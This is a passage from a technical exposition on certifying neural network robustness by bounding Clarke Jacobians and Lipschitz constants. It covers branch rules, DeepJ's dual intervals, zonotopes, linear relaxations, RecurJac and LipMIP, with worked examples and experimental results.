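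We can assemble an ordinary Jacobian from partial derivatives, each computed with the other inputs held fixed. According to the appendix to *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, this doesn't work for Clarke Jacobians, because in general the set assembled from partial derivatives neither contains the Clarke Jacobian nor is contained in it. For example, min(|x₁|, |x₂|) is 0 along both axes, so both partial derivatives at the origin are 0. Near the origin, however, the function has the gradients (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), depending on the direction. The Clarke Jacobian at the origin is the diamond with these four corners, while the partial derivatives give only its center.

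### Conservative fields

If we keep every possible slope at each kink, the chain rule produces the set [0, 2] at 0, which isn't the Clarke Jacobian of x there. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) introduces a class of derivatives that includes such sets.

A set-valued map D is a conservative field for f if, along every curve γ(t) that is the integral of its own velocity,

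d/dt f(γ(t)) = v · γ′(t) for every v in D(γ(t)),

at almost every time t. D must also be nonempty and bounded at each point and satisfy a mild continuity condition.

So every element of D has to give the same rate of change along the curve. The set [0, 2] at 0 meets this condition even though it contains different slopes. A curve on the real line that passes through 0 with nonzero speed is there only for an instant, and such instants have zero total length. If the curve stays at 0 for longer, its velocity is 0, so every slope gives a rate of change of 0. The extra slopes therefore never give a wrong rate over a positive length of time.

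Conservative fields are easier to combine than Clarke Jacobians. If D₁ is a conservative field for f₁ and D₂ for f₂, then D₁ + D₂ is a conservative field for f₁ + f₂, and a similar rule holds for compositions. Applying the chain rule node by node therefore always gives a conservative field, though it may not give the Clarke Jacobian.

The convex hull of D(x) always contains ∂f(x), so a verifier that keeps all possible slopes at each kink and takes the hull gets a sound enclosure, however the programmer wrote the function. Bolte and Pauwels also derive a Lipschitz bound directly from D. Between two points, the output changes by at most M times the distance, where M is the largest norm of any element of D over a convex region that contains both points.

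A conservative field equals the ordinary gradient at almost every point, but at individual points it can be far from the true derivative. For example, a conservative field for a constant function can contain −1, 0 and 1 at x = 0 and all of [0, 2] at x = 1.

We also need the hull to locate minima. For |x|, the field with D(0) = {−1, 1} is conservative, but D(0) doesn't contain 0, even though |x| has its minimum there. The hull [−1, 1] does contain 0, and the hull contains 0 at every local minimum or maximum. Laurel and colleagues use this fact to rule out minima and maxima. If an enclosure of the derivatives over a region excludes 0, the region contains no local minimum or maximum.

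The functions that matter here have conservative fields, although in a technical sense most Lipschitz functions don't. They have them because the theory covers all locally Lipschitz functions whose graphs we can describe with finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, including ReLU networks. An extension of the theory covers exponentials and logarithms.

### The branch rule

Clarke's rules don't cover conditional branches, because a branch can make the output jump. Laurel and colleagues add a rule for branches using the theory of piecewise differentiable functions. A function is piecewise differentiable if it is continuous and, around every point, there are finitely many differentiable functions, called its pieces, such that its value at each point nearby equals the value of one of them. For ReLU, the pieces are 0 and x.

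If the pieces have continuous derivatives, the Clarke Jacobian at x lies in the convex hull of the Jacobians of the active pieces, those whose value at x equals f(x). Laurel and colleagues state this as an equality, but the hull can be too large. For example, the pieces of (x == 0 ? 0 : x) are 0 and x. Both are active at x = 0, so the hull is [0, 1], but the program equals x everywhere, so its Clarke Jacobian is {1}. The hull is still sound, and it includes the correct slope, which automatic differentiation misses here.

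A conditional branch shows its pieces openly, since they are its two arms. For (g(x) > c ? f₁ : f₂), the rule is:

- If g(x) > c, then ∂f(x) = ∂f₁(x).
- If g(x) < c, then ∂f(x) = ∂f₂(x).
- If g(x) = c, then ∂f(x) ⊆ co(∂f₁(x) ∪ ∂f₂(x)).

The first two cases hold because a continuous guard keeps its outcome at all nearby points. At the decision boundary, some nearby points use f₁ and others f₂. Every limit of nearby Jacobians then comes from one of the arms, so the hull of both sets contains all these limits.

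For ReLU, written as (x > 0 ? x : 0), the arms have slopes 1 and 0, so the rule gives [0, 1] at x = 0. For (x > 0 ? x² : 3x), both arms equal 0 at x = 0, where their slopes are 0 and 3, so the rule gives [0, 3]. Automatic differentiation returns 3 at x = 0 because the guard is false and the program runs the second arm.

The rule also works for nested branches. Unrolling them gives a finite list of pieces, because the language has no recursion or while loops. A guard that combines several tests becomes nested simple tests. For example, "if c₁ < x and x < c₂" becomes a test of c₁ < x with a test of x < c₂ inside its first arm. Laurel and colleagues find branches especially useful for image rotation, where each new pixel is a blend of neighboring pixels and the formula changes from one grid cell to the next.

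DeepJ, the tool of Laurel and colleagues, extends the rule from single points to whole boxes by using intervals.

### The agreement condition

The branch rule is valid only if the branch is piecewise differentiable. Laurel and colleagues prove that this holds under three conditions:

- f₁ is piecewise differentiable where g(x) ≥ c.
- f₂ is piecewise differentiable where g(x) ≤ c.
- f₁(x) = f₂(x) wherever g(x) = c.

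The step function meets the first two conditions because its arms are constants, but it fails the third because at x = 0 one arm is 1 and the other is 0. Applying the branch rule anyway would give the hull of {0} and {0}, which is {0}, and would falsely prove that the function is constant. Laurel and colleagues therefore define the result as the set of all matrices when the arms disagree, which is sound but places no limit on the derivative.

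The branches must agree exactly where they meet. Replacing (1 − cos x)/x with a Taylor polynomial near 0 fails this condition because it creates a jump at the switch, even though the jump is too small for any ordinary floating-point test to detect.

The first two conditions also matter. The arms of (x > 0 ? √x : 0) agree at x = 0 and the output is continuous. But the slope of √x is 1/(2√x), which grows without limit as x approaches 0, so no finite set of slopes can bound the function near 0.

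The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, (ReLU(x) > 0 ? x : 0) is another way to write ReLU, but its guard expression is 0 for every x ≤ 0. The third condition therefore requires the arms x and 0 to agree for every x ≤ 0, but they differ when x < 0. Guards on the output of a ReLU are natural in a neural network, and a continuous function with such a guard can fail the condition. Testing the input of the ReLU instead avoids the problem.

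The opposite error is more dangerous. The theorem as stated has no condition on the guard, but it needs g to be continuous. Let g(x) = (x > 0 ? 1 : −1), and consider

(g(x) > 0 ? 1 : 0).

This is the step function again, but it satisfies all three conditions. The third holds because g never equals 0, so there is no point where the arms have to agree. To be safe, a verifier must apply the agreement condition to every branch in the program, including those inside guards. It would then reject g, whose arms are 1 and −1 at x = 0.

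### Checking that the arms agree

No algorithm can check the agreement condition for every program. Laurel and colleagues derive this from Richardson's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every expression E(x) in a certain class whether it is zero for all x. The class contains expressions made from a variable x, certain constants such as π, addition, multiplication, and functions such as sin, exp and |x|. The difficulty comes largely from the sine function, because sin(πx) is 0 exactly when x is a whole number. This lets the expressions encode equations in whole numbers, and no general method can decide whether such equations have solutions.

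They only sketch the proof, but one way to fill it in is to add a second input y and consider the program

(y > 0 ? E(x) : 0).

Its decision boundary is the line y = 0, where x can take any value. The arms agree on this line exactly when E(x) is zero for all x. So an algorithm that could always decide whether the arms agree could also decide whether E is zero everywhere, which no algorithm can do, by Richardson's theorem.

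Not every case is hard. If the guard and both arms use only ReLU, addition and multiplication by known rational constants, they are linear on each of finitely many regions. An algorithm can then always decide the question by solving a few linear programs in each region, although the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. If the arms are polynomials, other algorithms can always decide the question, but they quickly become too slow.

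There are three practical ways to deal with the problem. The first, which some languages use, is to allow only a fixed list of continuous operations, such as ReLU, max, min and |x|. Each operation has to be proved continuous only once, and programs in the language need no further check. However, programmers can't write their own branches, even when the arms agree.

A verifier can also use a solver to search for an input with g(x) = c and f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x). If the solver proves that no such input exists, the arms agree. If it finds one, the verifier should not use the branch rule, although the function may still be continuous, as the ReLU guard shows. If the solver runs out of time, a sound verifier has to treat agreement as unproved.

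Laurel and colleagues rely on the programmer, or on a separate analysis that may not always succeed, to establish that the two arms of a branch agree. This allows the widest range of programs, but the proof then rests on an assumption that the verifier hasn't checked. If a programmer wrongly declares that the arms agree, the verifier can report a false property as proved, even if every later step is correct.

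## Bounding derivatives forward with dual intervals

The Clarke Jacobian rules apply at a single point, but a verifier needs derivatives for a whole box. DeepJ, the tool of Laurel and colleagues, gets them by running forward-mode automatic differentiation on intervals. Each node of the computation graph carries two intervals: a value part, which contains its values on the box, and a derivative part, which contains its Clarke derivatives there. Together they form a dual interval, written

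[a, b] + [c, d]ε.

### Rules for smooth operations

One pass computes derivatives with respect to one input. That input starts with the derivative part [1, 1], while the other inputs and all constants start with [0, 0]. The operations then follow the rules for dual numbers, using interval arithmetic. For two dual intervals [a, b] + [c, d]ε and [e, f] + [g, h]ε:

- The sum is ([a, b] + [e, f]) + ([c, d] + [g, h])ε.
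- The product has the value part [a, b] · [e, f] and the derivative part [a, b] · [g, h] + [c, d] · [e, f].
- The quotient has the value part [a, b] / [e, f] and the derivative part ([c, d] · [e, f] − [a, b] · [g, h]) / [e, f]².
- A smooth function s, such as tanh, turns [a, b] + [c, d]ε into s([a, b]) + (s′([a, b]) · [c, d])ε.

For x − x² on [0.4, 0.6], we start with [0.4, 0.6] + [1, 1]ε. Squaring gives [0.16, 0.36] + [0.8, 1.2]ε, and the difference is [0.04, 0.44] + [−0.2, 0.2]ε. The value part is as wide as in plain interval arithmetic, but the derivative part is exact. Using this derivative range, the mean value enclosure gives the tighter bound [0.23, 0.27].

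Some operations, such as √x at 0 and division by 0, have no derivative. If the incoming interval contains such a point, the derivative part becomes the whole real line, which is sound but useless. Every later operation that depends on this result also returns the whole real line.

### Rules for branches

For a conditional branch (g(x) > c ? f₁ : f₂), DeepJ computes an interval for g on the box. It evaluates only f₁ if the whole interval lies above c, and only f₂ if the whole interval lies below c. Otherwise the interval doesn't determine which arm applies, so DeepJ evaluates both and joins their value parts and their derivative parts. It ignores the derivative of g because g only selects an arm.

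If the guard tests a single input variable, DeepJ also narrows the box for each arm. Consider (x > 0 ? x² : 3x) on [−1, 1]. The first arm only runs for positive x, so DeepJ evaluates it on [0, 1] and gets [0, 1] + [0, 2]ε. It evaluates the second arm on [−1, 0] and gets [−3, 0] + [3, 3]ε. The join is

[−3, 1] + [0, 3]ε,

which is as tight as a dual interval can be here. Without narrowing, both arms would run on all of [−1, 1], and the result would be [−3, 3] + [−2, 3]ε.

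Finding the best narrowing for an arbitrary guard is undecidable, so DeepJ evaluates both arms on the full box for all other guards. This affects ReLU because its guard usually tests the result of an earlier layer. For (2x − 1 > 0 ? 2x − 1 : 0) on [0, 1], the arms give [−1, 1] + [2, 2]ε and [0, 0] + [0, 0]ε, and their join is [−1, 1] + [0, 2]ε. The derivative part is correct, but the value part includes negative numbers, which ReLU never returns. A separate rule for ReLU, min and max avoids this by applying the operation directly to the value parts and joining only the derivative parts. Laurel and colleagues use such a rule for min and max in their main example.

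### Example: changing the contrast of an image

The example bounds how much a network's output changes when the contrast of its input image varies. A number α controls the contrast, and each pixel x, between 0 and 1, becomes

max(0, min(1, (x − 0.5α)/(1 − α))).

At α = 0 the pixel is unchanged. As α grows, bright pixels get brighter and dark pixels get darker, until they reach 1 or 0. For a pixel with x = 0.95 and α in [0, 0.1], the steps are:

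1. α is [0, 0.1] + [1, 1]ε.
2. The numerator, 0.95 − 0.5α, is [0.9, 0.95] + [−0.5, −0.5]ε.
3. The denominator, 1 − α, is [0.9, 1] + [−1, −1]ε.
4. The quotient is [0.9, 1.06] + [0.4, 0.62]ε.
5. The minimum of 1 and the quotient is [0.9, 1] + [0, 0.62]ε.
6. The maximum of 0 and this result is the same, because 0.9 is greater than 0.

In step 5, the quotient's interval contains numbers on both sides of 1, so either argument could be the minimum. The constant 1 has derivative 0 and the quotient has a derivative in [0.4, 0.62], so the join is [0, 0.62].

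The result is sound but wider than necessary. The quotient reaches 1 only at α = 0.1, so clipping changes nothing in this range, and the slope stays between 0.45 and 0.56. The upper bound of 1.06 comes from dividing the largest numerator, at α = 0, by the smallest denominator, at α = 0.1. This overestimate makes the guard undecided and adds the slope 0.

The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, with tanh in both layers and weights that are all 1 or −1. The other pixel is 0.2, which becomes [0.15, 0.22] + [−0.43, −0.25]ε. Passing both pixels through the network gives the derivative parts [−0.17, 0.14] and [0.13, 0.68] for the hidden neurons, and [−0.01, 0.19] and [−0.84, 0.012] for the outputs.

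The largest absolute value in the output intervals is 0.84, which is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant when we measure the output change by its largest component. So neither output changes by more than 0.084 as α goes from 0 to 0.1. The exact constant is about 0.43, roughly half the bound.

The derivative intervals for both outputs contain 0, so DeepJ can't rule out a local minimum or maximum in this range. But neither output has one inside the range, because the first always rises with α and the second always falls.

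### The soundness theorem and its missing condition

The soundness theorem states that the interval Jacobian DeepJ computes for a box X contains the Clarke Jacobian ∂f(x) at every x in X. Laurel and colleagues prove the theorem one operation at a time. For branches, narrowing never removes an input with g(x) > c from the first arm's box, so the interval for f₁ contains the correct derivatives. The case g(x) < c works the same way. If g(x) = c, the input is in both boxes, and the join contains the convex hull of the Clarke Jacobians of both arms.

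The last case assumes that this hull contains the Clarke Jacobian of the whole branch. The branch rule guarantees this only if the arms agree at the decision boundary. The paper's definition of the interval Jacobian includes this condition and returns the set of all matrices if it fails. But its definition of the forward evaluator, the procedure that uses dual intervals, omits the condition from the branch rule. The paper also states a theorem that the two definitions always give the same result.

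The step function (x > 0 ? 1 : 0) is a counterexample. On [−1, 1], the guard is undecided, so the forward evaluator runs both arms:

- The first arm gives [1, 1] + [0, 0]ε.
- The second arm gives [0, 0] + [0, 0]ε.
- The join is [0, 1] + [0, 0]ε.

The value part is correct, but the derivative part gives the same false Lipschitz bound of 0 as ordinary automatic differentiation. The definition with the agreement condition instead returns the whole real line for the derivative.

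The test for local minima and maxima can fail too. For (x > 0 ? x − 5 : x) on [−1, 1], the evaluator returns [−5, 0] + [1, 1]ε. The function has a local maximum at x = 0, where its value is 0 and all nearby values are negative, but the test rules out any local maximum inside the interval because the derivative part excludes 0.

Laurel and colleagues leave the agreement check to the programmer or a separate analysis, so DeepJ's rules detect a missing derivative, such as that of √x at 0, but not a jump. This limitation does not affect proofs that use only the value part. It also does not affect the paper's experiments, because ReLU and the image changes in them are all continuous.

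### Cost

DeepJ needs one pass for each input whose derivative we want. It can run the passes in parallel, and it computes the value parts only once because they are the same in every pass. This approach suits image changes that depend on one or two numbers, such as an angle or a contrast level. Derivatives with respect to every pixel would take much more computation. Even a small MNIST image of a handwritten digit would need 784 passes, one for each pixel.

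Without branches, dual intervals take only a constant factor more operations than ordinary arithmetic. For example, multiplying two of them takes 12 ordinary multiplications. Each node stores two intervals, however long the computation is.

Nested branches can make the amount of computation exponential. In a decision tree with 20 levels of tests, an ordinary run performs 20 tests and reaches one leaf, but if every guard is undecided, DeepJ has to evaluate all 2²⁰ (over a million) leaves. Sequential branches take much less computation, as long as the program joins the arms after each branch and continues with one result. A ReLU network works this way, with one join per neuron.

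### Experiments on image classifiers

Laurel and colleagues tested DeepJ on ReLU networks for MNIST and for CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs. The largest network has four convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and more than 62,000 neurons. They applied three changes to the images:

- **Haze** turns each pixel x into (1 − α)x + α, which moves it toward white.
- **Contrast** uses the formula from the example above.
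- **Rotation** turns the image by an angle θ.

They considered ranges of α up to [0, 0.63] and angles up to about 18 degrees in either direction. In each case, they bounded the local Lipschitz constant of the network's output with respect to α or θ and averaged the bounds over 100 correctly classified images. They also combined the changes in pairs, using 10 images for each pair.

No earlier method could analyze these combinations of image changes and networks, so Laurel and colleagues built a baseline. It multiplies DeepJ's local bound for the image change by a global Lipschitz bound for the network, which is the product of the layers' norms. A global bound has to hold for all images, so it can't make use of ReLUs that stay at 0 for the images in question. DeepJ's bounds were tighter than the baseline's in every case, often by several orders of magnitude.

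Many of the bounds are still too large to be useful. For rotation on the largest CIFAR10 network, they appear on a scale from 10⁹ to 10¹². If each class score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10⁹ and the correct class leads by 10 points, the network is guaranteed to keep its answer only for rotations of less than 5 billionths of a radian.

Laurel and colleagues also looked for ranges where the score of the correct class has no stationary point, by proving that its derivative is never 0. They split each range of α or θ into 25 subintervals and added up the widths of those where the derivative part excluded 0. For the largest CIFAR10 network, the best total was 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ on average for haze and 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ for rotation. A smaller CIFAR10 network with two convolutional layers did much better, with 4.2 × 10⁻³ for haze and 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ for rotation. In a separate test of networks with 3 to 9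 layers, the certified ranges shrank as the number of layers grew.

### The effect of subintervals

Splitting the range of α or θ tightens the bounds. DeepJ bounds the Lipschitz constant on each subinterval and takes the largest result. This is sound for a continuous function, because its change across the whole range is the sum of its changes across the subintervals.

In the contrast example, the pixel 0.95 had the derivative part [0, 0.62] for α in [0, 0.1]. On the smaller interval [0, 0.04], the quotient lies in [0.93, 0.99], so the guard has the same outcome throughout and the constant 1 no longer contributes a slope of 0. The derivative part is now [0.43, 0.51], close to the exact range of [0.45, 0.49].

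In the experiments, Laurel and colleagues used 2, 5, 9 and 25 subintervals, and 25 gave much tighter bounds than no splitting. These are the runtimes for the largest CIFAR10 network, in seconds per 100 images:

| Subintervals | Haze, median | Rotation, median | Rotation, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no splitting) | 14.7 | 83.7 | 734.7 |
| 2 | 29.1 | 167.0 | 635.4 |
| 5 | 71.9 | 211.3 | 475.4 |
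| 9 | 130.3 | 339.3 | 768.1 |
| 25 | 360.9 | 880.6 | 1,029.7 |

For haze, runtime grows in proportion to the number of subintervals. For rotation, the median runtime with 25 subintervals is only about 10 times that with one, and using 5 subintervals reduces the maximum runtime from 734.7 to 475.4 seconds. The maximum for a fully connected MNIST network also fell, from 117.9 to 81.2 seconds.

Splitting can save time because smaller intervals leave fewer guards undecided. Rotation uses a different formula in each grid cell, so a wide range of angles makes DeepJ evaluate many nested arms. Laurel and colleagues saw this exponential growth for rotations beyond 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in either direction.

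The baseline took a median of 0.06 seconds for haze but 66.2 seconds for rotation, because it also uses DeepJ to bound the rotation itself.

When two changes are combined and each parameter's range is split into 9 subintervals, DeepJ has to analyze 81 boxes. For haze followed by rotation on the largest CIFAR10 network, this raised the median runtime from 50.4 to 701.8 seconds per 10 images.

### Rounding errors

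The standard version of DeepJ ignores rounding errors, so its proofs hold only in exact arithmetic. An optional version accounts for every rounding mode and every order of operations. In the tests without splitting, the Lipschitz bounds of the two versions differed by less than one part in 10¹⁰, but the optional version took up to 4.1 times as long.

### Tighter bounds and higher derivatives

Intervals can't represent the fact that two quantities depend on the same input, which is why the contrast example combined a numerator and a denominator from different values of α. *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Yang et al., 2022) addresses this with zonotopes. A zonotope expresses each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols n₁, n₂, …, each ranging over [−1, 1].

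For x in [0.4, 0.6], we write x = 0.5 + 0.1n₁. Squaring gives

x² = 0.25 + 0.1n₁ + 0.01n₁².

The last term lies in [0, 0.01], so we can replace it with 0.005 + 0.005n₂. When we subtract x² from x, the n₁ terms cancel and leave 0.245 − 0.005n₂. This gives the exact range, [0.24, 0.25].

The method applies the same idea to derivatives, including higher-order ones. For second derivatives, it computes four quantities for each program variable: its value, its derivatives with respect to two chosen inputs, and the mixed second derivative. For derivatives of order D, it computes 2ᴰ quantities per variable. The zonotopes track how all these quantities depend on each other. On a small network with five inputs, zonotope bounds were up to 4.76 times tighter than interval bounds for first derivatives and up to 6.98 times tighter for second derivatives.

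The gains were much larger for Lipschitz bounds on deep networks. With haze applied to MNIST images, zonotopes gave bounds up to 6 times tighter than intervals for a network with 3 layers, 31 times for 4 layers and 216 times for 5 layers. For a larger network with 4,106 neurons, the bounds were up to 11,850 times tighter. Zonotopes took little extra time, at 5.9 milliseconds per image for the 5-layer network compared with 4.0 for intervals.

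The programming language in this paper has no conditional branches, and the test networks use SoftPlus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth function similar to ReLU. The results therefore don't show how much zonotopes would help with kinks or undecided guards.

Even zonotopes lose precision when they bound a long formula one operation at a time. This is a particular problem for derivatives, because differentiating a single division creates four nonlinear operations. Laurel, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*, introduce Pasado, a tool that bounds the whole expression produced by the chain, product or quotient rule at once. It works in three steps:

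1. Evaluate the expression at sample points and fit a linear function to the results.
2. Compute the largest gap between the linear function and the expression over the whole region.
3. Shift the linear function up and down by this gap to get an upper and a lower bound.

The sample points affect only how tight the bounds are. Soundness comes from the second step, which provably finds the largest gap by checking a small set of points, nearly all on the edge of the region. For the largest convolutional network tested, the Lipschitz bounds were up to 2,750 times tighter than those of the earlier zonotope method.

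Pasado can also analyze programs that solve differential equations in a fixed number of steps, by unrolling the loop. For a simple climate model, it proves that a higher starting temperature always leads to a higher temperature after 12 steps, even when the atmospheric conditions are known only within a range. The earlier methods were not precise enough to prove this.

The position paper *Abstract Interpretation for Automatic Differentiation* (2024) argues that analyses of derivative code should exploit its special structure, as Pasado does. It reports bounds orders of magnitude tighter for coordinate networks, which are used in computer graphics to map a position to a property such as color.

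More recent work aims to automate the design of such bounds for programs in general. Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2025) point out in *Universal Synthesis of Differentiably Tunable Numerical Abstract Transformers* that existing tools rely on handwritten rules for each operation and each kind of enclosure. These rules are fixed, so users can't trade precision for speed to suit a task. The paper's method generates adjustable rules automatically.

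## Bounding derivatives backward with linear relaxations

Dual intervals need one pass per input, so working backward from the output is usually much faster for images. *RecurJac*, a method for bounding Jacobians, has versions for both directions. On a 10-layer network for CIFAR10 images, the backward version took 10.5 seconds per Lipschitz bound on one processor core, while two forward versions took one hour and five hours.

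Backward methods can also use linear functions instead of intervals. Like zonotopes, linear functions can represent the fact that two quantities depend on the same input.

### Linear relaxation of ReLU

A linear relaxation bounds an operation with two linear functions, one from below and one from above. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the output is z, and if u ≤ 0, the output is 0, so in both cases the operation is already linear. If l < 0 < u, we can use

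αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is a free choice.

For example, take F(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − x on [0, 1], where the true range is [−1/2, 0]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds. Since z = 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], the upper line for ReLU(z) is (z + 1)/2 = x, so F(x) ≤ x − x = 0. The lower line αz with α = 1/2 is x − 1/2, so F(x) ≥ −1/2. Both bounds are exact. With α = 0, the lower bound would be −x, which can be as low as −1, so searching for a good α can tighten the bound.

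Backward bound propagation does the same for a whole computation graph. Li and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with the output F and moves toward the input, replacing one operation after another with a line. For a lower bound on F, it uses the lower line for an operation with a positive coefficient and the upper line for one with a negative coefficient. The result is a linear function of x that lies below F on the whole box and has its minimum at a corner.

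One such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. But the lines for each ReLU depend on l and u, so the verifier must compute these bounds first. The simplest way to get tight bounds is to run the same procedure on the part of the graph that ends at that ReLU.

### A second graph for the derivative

Shi and colleagues use this machinery to bound the Clarke Jacobian. Consider a network with weight matrices W₁, …, Wₙ and a layer of ReLUs between each matrix and the next. Let Δᵢ be the diagonal matrix of the ReLU slopes in layer i. The chain rule, starting from the output, is

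Jₙ = Wₙ, and Jᵢ = Jᵢ₊₁ Δᵢ Wᵢ for i = n − 1, …, 1.

J₁ is the derivative of the network with respect to its input. Shi and colleagues extend the network's graph with nodes for all the products used to compute J₁. These nodes use the slope of each ReLU. The forward part of the graph provides an interval for each ReLU's input, which determines whether the slope is 0, 1 or anything in [0, 1].

A final node computes the norm of J₁. If we measure changes in the input and the output by their largest component, this norm is the largest row sum of absolute values. Backward propagation starts at the norm and passes through J₁, J₂ and so on up to Jₙ. Since Jₙ is the known matrix Wₙ, the result is a number, an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

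The bound is sound because the set of all these products contains the Clarke Jacobian.

Multiplying by a weight matrix is linear, so only two operations need new relaxations. One is the absolute value in the norm. For an entry J in [L, U], the line through (L, |L|) and (U, |U|) bounds |J| from above. On [−1, 3] the bound is |J| ≤ 0.5J + 1.5, whereas *RecurJac* uses the constant 3. The other operation is the product of J and a ReLU slope.

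### The product J · Δ

From here on, J stands for a single entry of the matrix Jᵢ₊₁ and Δ for the slope of the matching ReLU. If the slope is known, the product is simply J or 0. If the ReLU input can have either sign, Δ can be anything in [0, 1], and the bounds depend on the sign of J:

- If J is never negative, then 0 ≤ J · Δ ≤ J.
- If J is never positive, then J ≤ J · Δ ≤ 0.

In both cases the bounds are already linear in J. The harder case is L < 0 < U, where J can have either sign. The largest possible value of J · Δ is ReLU(J), which equals J for positive J and 0 for negative J. The smallest is min(J, 0), which equals −ReLU(−J).

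So the exact bounds on this product are themselves ReLU functions, and we can relax them in the same way as before. The curve ReLU(J) bends upward, so the line joining its ends, (L, 0) and (U, U), lies on or above it. The curve min(J, 0) bends downward, so the line joining (L, L) and (U, 0) lies on or below it. This gives

L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ J · Δ ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

For J in [−1, 3], the upper line is 3(J + 1)/4 and the lower line is −(3 − J)/4:

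| J | True range of J · Δ | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | [−1, 0] | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | {0} | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | [0, 1] | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | [0, 3] | 0 | 3 |

The lines are exact at both ends and loosest at J = 0, where the product must be 0 but the lines allow anything from −0.75 to 0.75.

Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines is better. Any valid upper line must be at least 0 at J = L, because Δ could be 0, and at least U at J = U, because Δ could be 1. It is therefore at least as high as the upper line given above at both ends, and so everywhere in between. The same argument works for the lower line. An ordinary ReLU has no such best lower line, which is why α is a free choice there.

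The construction extends to other activation functions. If the slope Δ lies in [p, q], the largest value of J · Δ is the larger of pJ and qJ. This is again a convex function of J, so the line joining its endpoints bounds it from above. For tanh with an input in [−1, 1], for example, p is about 0.42 and q is 1.

### Why RecurJac's bounds are looser

*RecurJac* improves on Fast-Lip, an earlier method that bounds the Jacobian of a ReLU network one layer at a time. Fast-Lip loses precision quickly with depth and gives useful robustness proofs only for networks with fewer than four layers.

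The main idea of *RecurJac* is to use the signs of the entries J. Suppose J is positive, the ReLU's slope is Δ, and the next weight is w, so that this ReLU contributes J · Δ · w to the derivative. For an upper bound, the worst case is the largest possible Δ if w is positive and the smallest if w is negative. The method can then multiply this slope into the weight matrices on either side, which leaves the same problem for a network with one fewer layer, and it repeats the step.

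On a 4-layer MNIST network trained to resist attacks, *RecurJac* proved that changing each pixel by up to 0.0735 could not change the network's prediction to the second most likely class. Fast-Lip proved this only for changes up to 0.0423. Both numbers are averages over 100 images.

If J can have either sign, *RecurJac* falls back on the constant bounds L ≤ J · Δ ≤ U. For J in [−1, 3], these bounds are −1 and 3. Plotted against J over this range, the two horizontal lines enclose an area of 16, compared with 8 for the sloped lines and 5 for the true set of values.

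The interval also loses the connection between terms that depend on the same J. Suppose two ReLUs in a layer receive the derivatives J and −J, and both pass them on with weight 1. Their total is

J · Δ₁ − J · Δ₂.

Its largest possible value is 3, at J = 3, Δ₁ = 1 and Δ₂ = 0. Intervals bound the first term by 3 and the second by 1, which gives a total bound of 4. The sloped lines bound the terms by 0.75J + 0.75 and 0.75 − 0.25J, and the sum of these, 0.5J + 1.5, is at most 3.

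The difference can be greater when both ReLUs are certainly active. Both slopes are then 1, and linear propagation gives the exact total, 0. But Shi and colleagues show that *RecurJac* uses intervals for entries of uncertain sign even when the slope is known, except in the last layer of ReLUs. In this example, intervals give [−4, 4].

Given the same bounds on the ReLU inputs, their method with this interval rule gives exactly the results of *RecurJac*.

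### Exact computation with LipMIP

Neither method tracks which ReLU slopes can occur together. For ReLU(x − 0.1) − ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], the derivative is the sum of the two ReLU slopes. Each slope can be 0 or 1, so both methods get the upper bound 2. But the first slope is 1 only for x > 0.1 and the second only for x < 0, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, avoids this by keeping x in the problem. It uses mixed-integer programming, which optimizes a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each ReLU with input z gets a variable a, which must be 1 if z is positive, must be 0 if z is negative, and can be either if z = 0. The ReLU output is a · z, and the same a serves as the slope in the chain rule. In the example, no x allows both slopes to be 1, so the result is 1. Slopes strictly between 0 and 1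 can be left out because the norm is convex.

The product p = J · a isn't linear, but for a equal to 0 or 1 and J in [L, U], four linear inequalities describe it exactly:

- p ≤ U · a and p ≤ J − L(1 − a)
- p ≥ L · a and p ≥ J − U(1 − a)

These are McCormick inequalities, a standard way to bound products. If we ignore the connection between a and z and let a be any number in [0, 1], the first two inequalities allow the largest p at a = (J − L)/(U − L), where both give p ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L). This is the upper line of Shi and colleagues, so the faster method gives up the connection between a and z.

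Computing the constant exactly can take time exponential in the number of ReLUs, but a solver that runs out of time can still return a sound upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that even approximating the constant is hard. Under a common complexity-theory assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. Every fast method must therefore give very loose bounds for some networks.

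### When the layerwise product is exact

LipMIP computes the exact constant only if the layerwise products give exactly the Clarke Jacobian. Jordan and Dimakis prove that they do if the network is in general position. General position means that, for any k ReLUs in a network with d inputs, the points where all k have input 0 form finitely many flat pieces of dimension d − k. In a network with two inputs, a single ReLU has input 0 along line segments, two ReLUs both have input 0 only at isolated points, and three never all have input 0 at the same point.

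ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) isn't in general position, because it has one input and its two ReLUs share a kink at x = 0, where the formula allows a slope of 2. Changing a bias slightly, to ReLU(x + 0.1) − ReLU(−x), separates the kinks. The formula still allows a slope of 2, which is now correct because the new function has that slope between −0.1 and 0.

Almost all networks are in general position, but some ordinary designs aren't. In a network without biases, every ReLU has input 0 at the origin, so the network can't be in general position if it has more ReLUs than inputs. The formula then allows every combination of slopes at the origin, including some that occur nowhere else.

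Max-pooling, which takes the maximum of several neurons, can have the same problem. *RecurJac* handles it by rewriting it as

max(h₁, h₂) = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂) − ReLU(−h₂).

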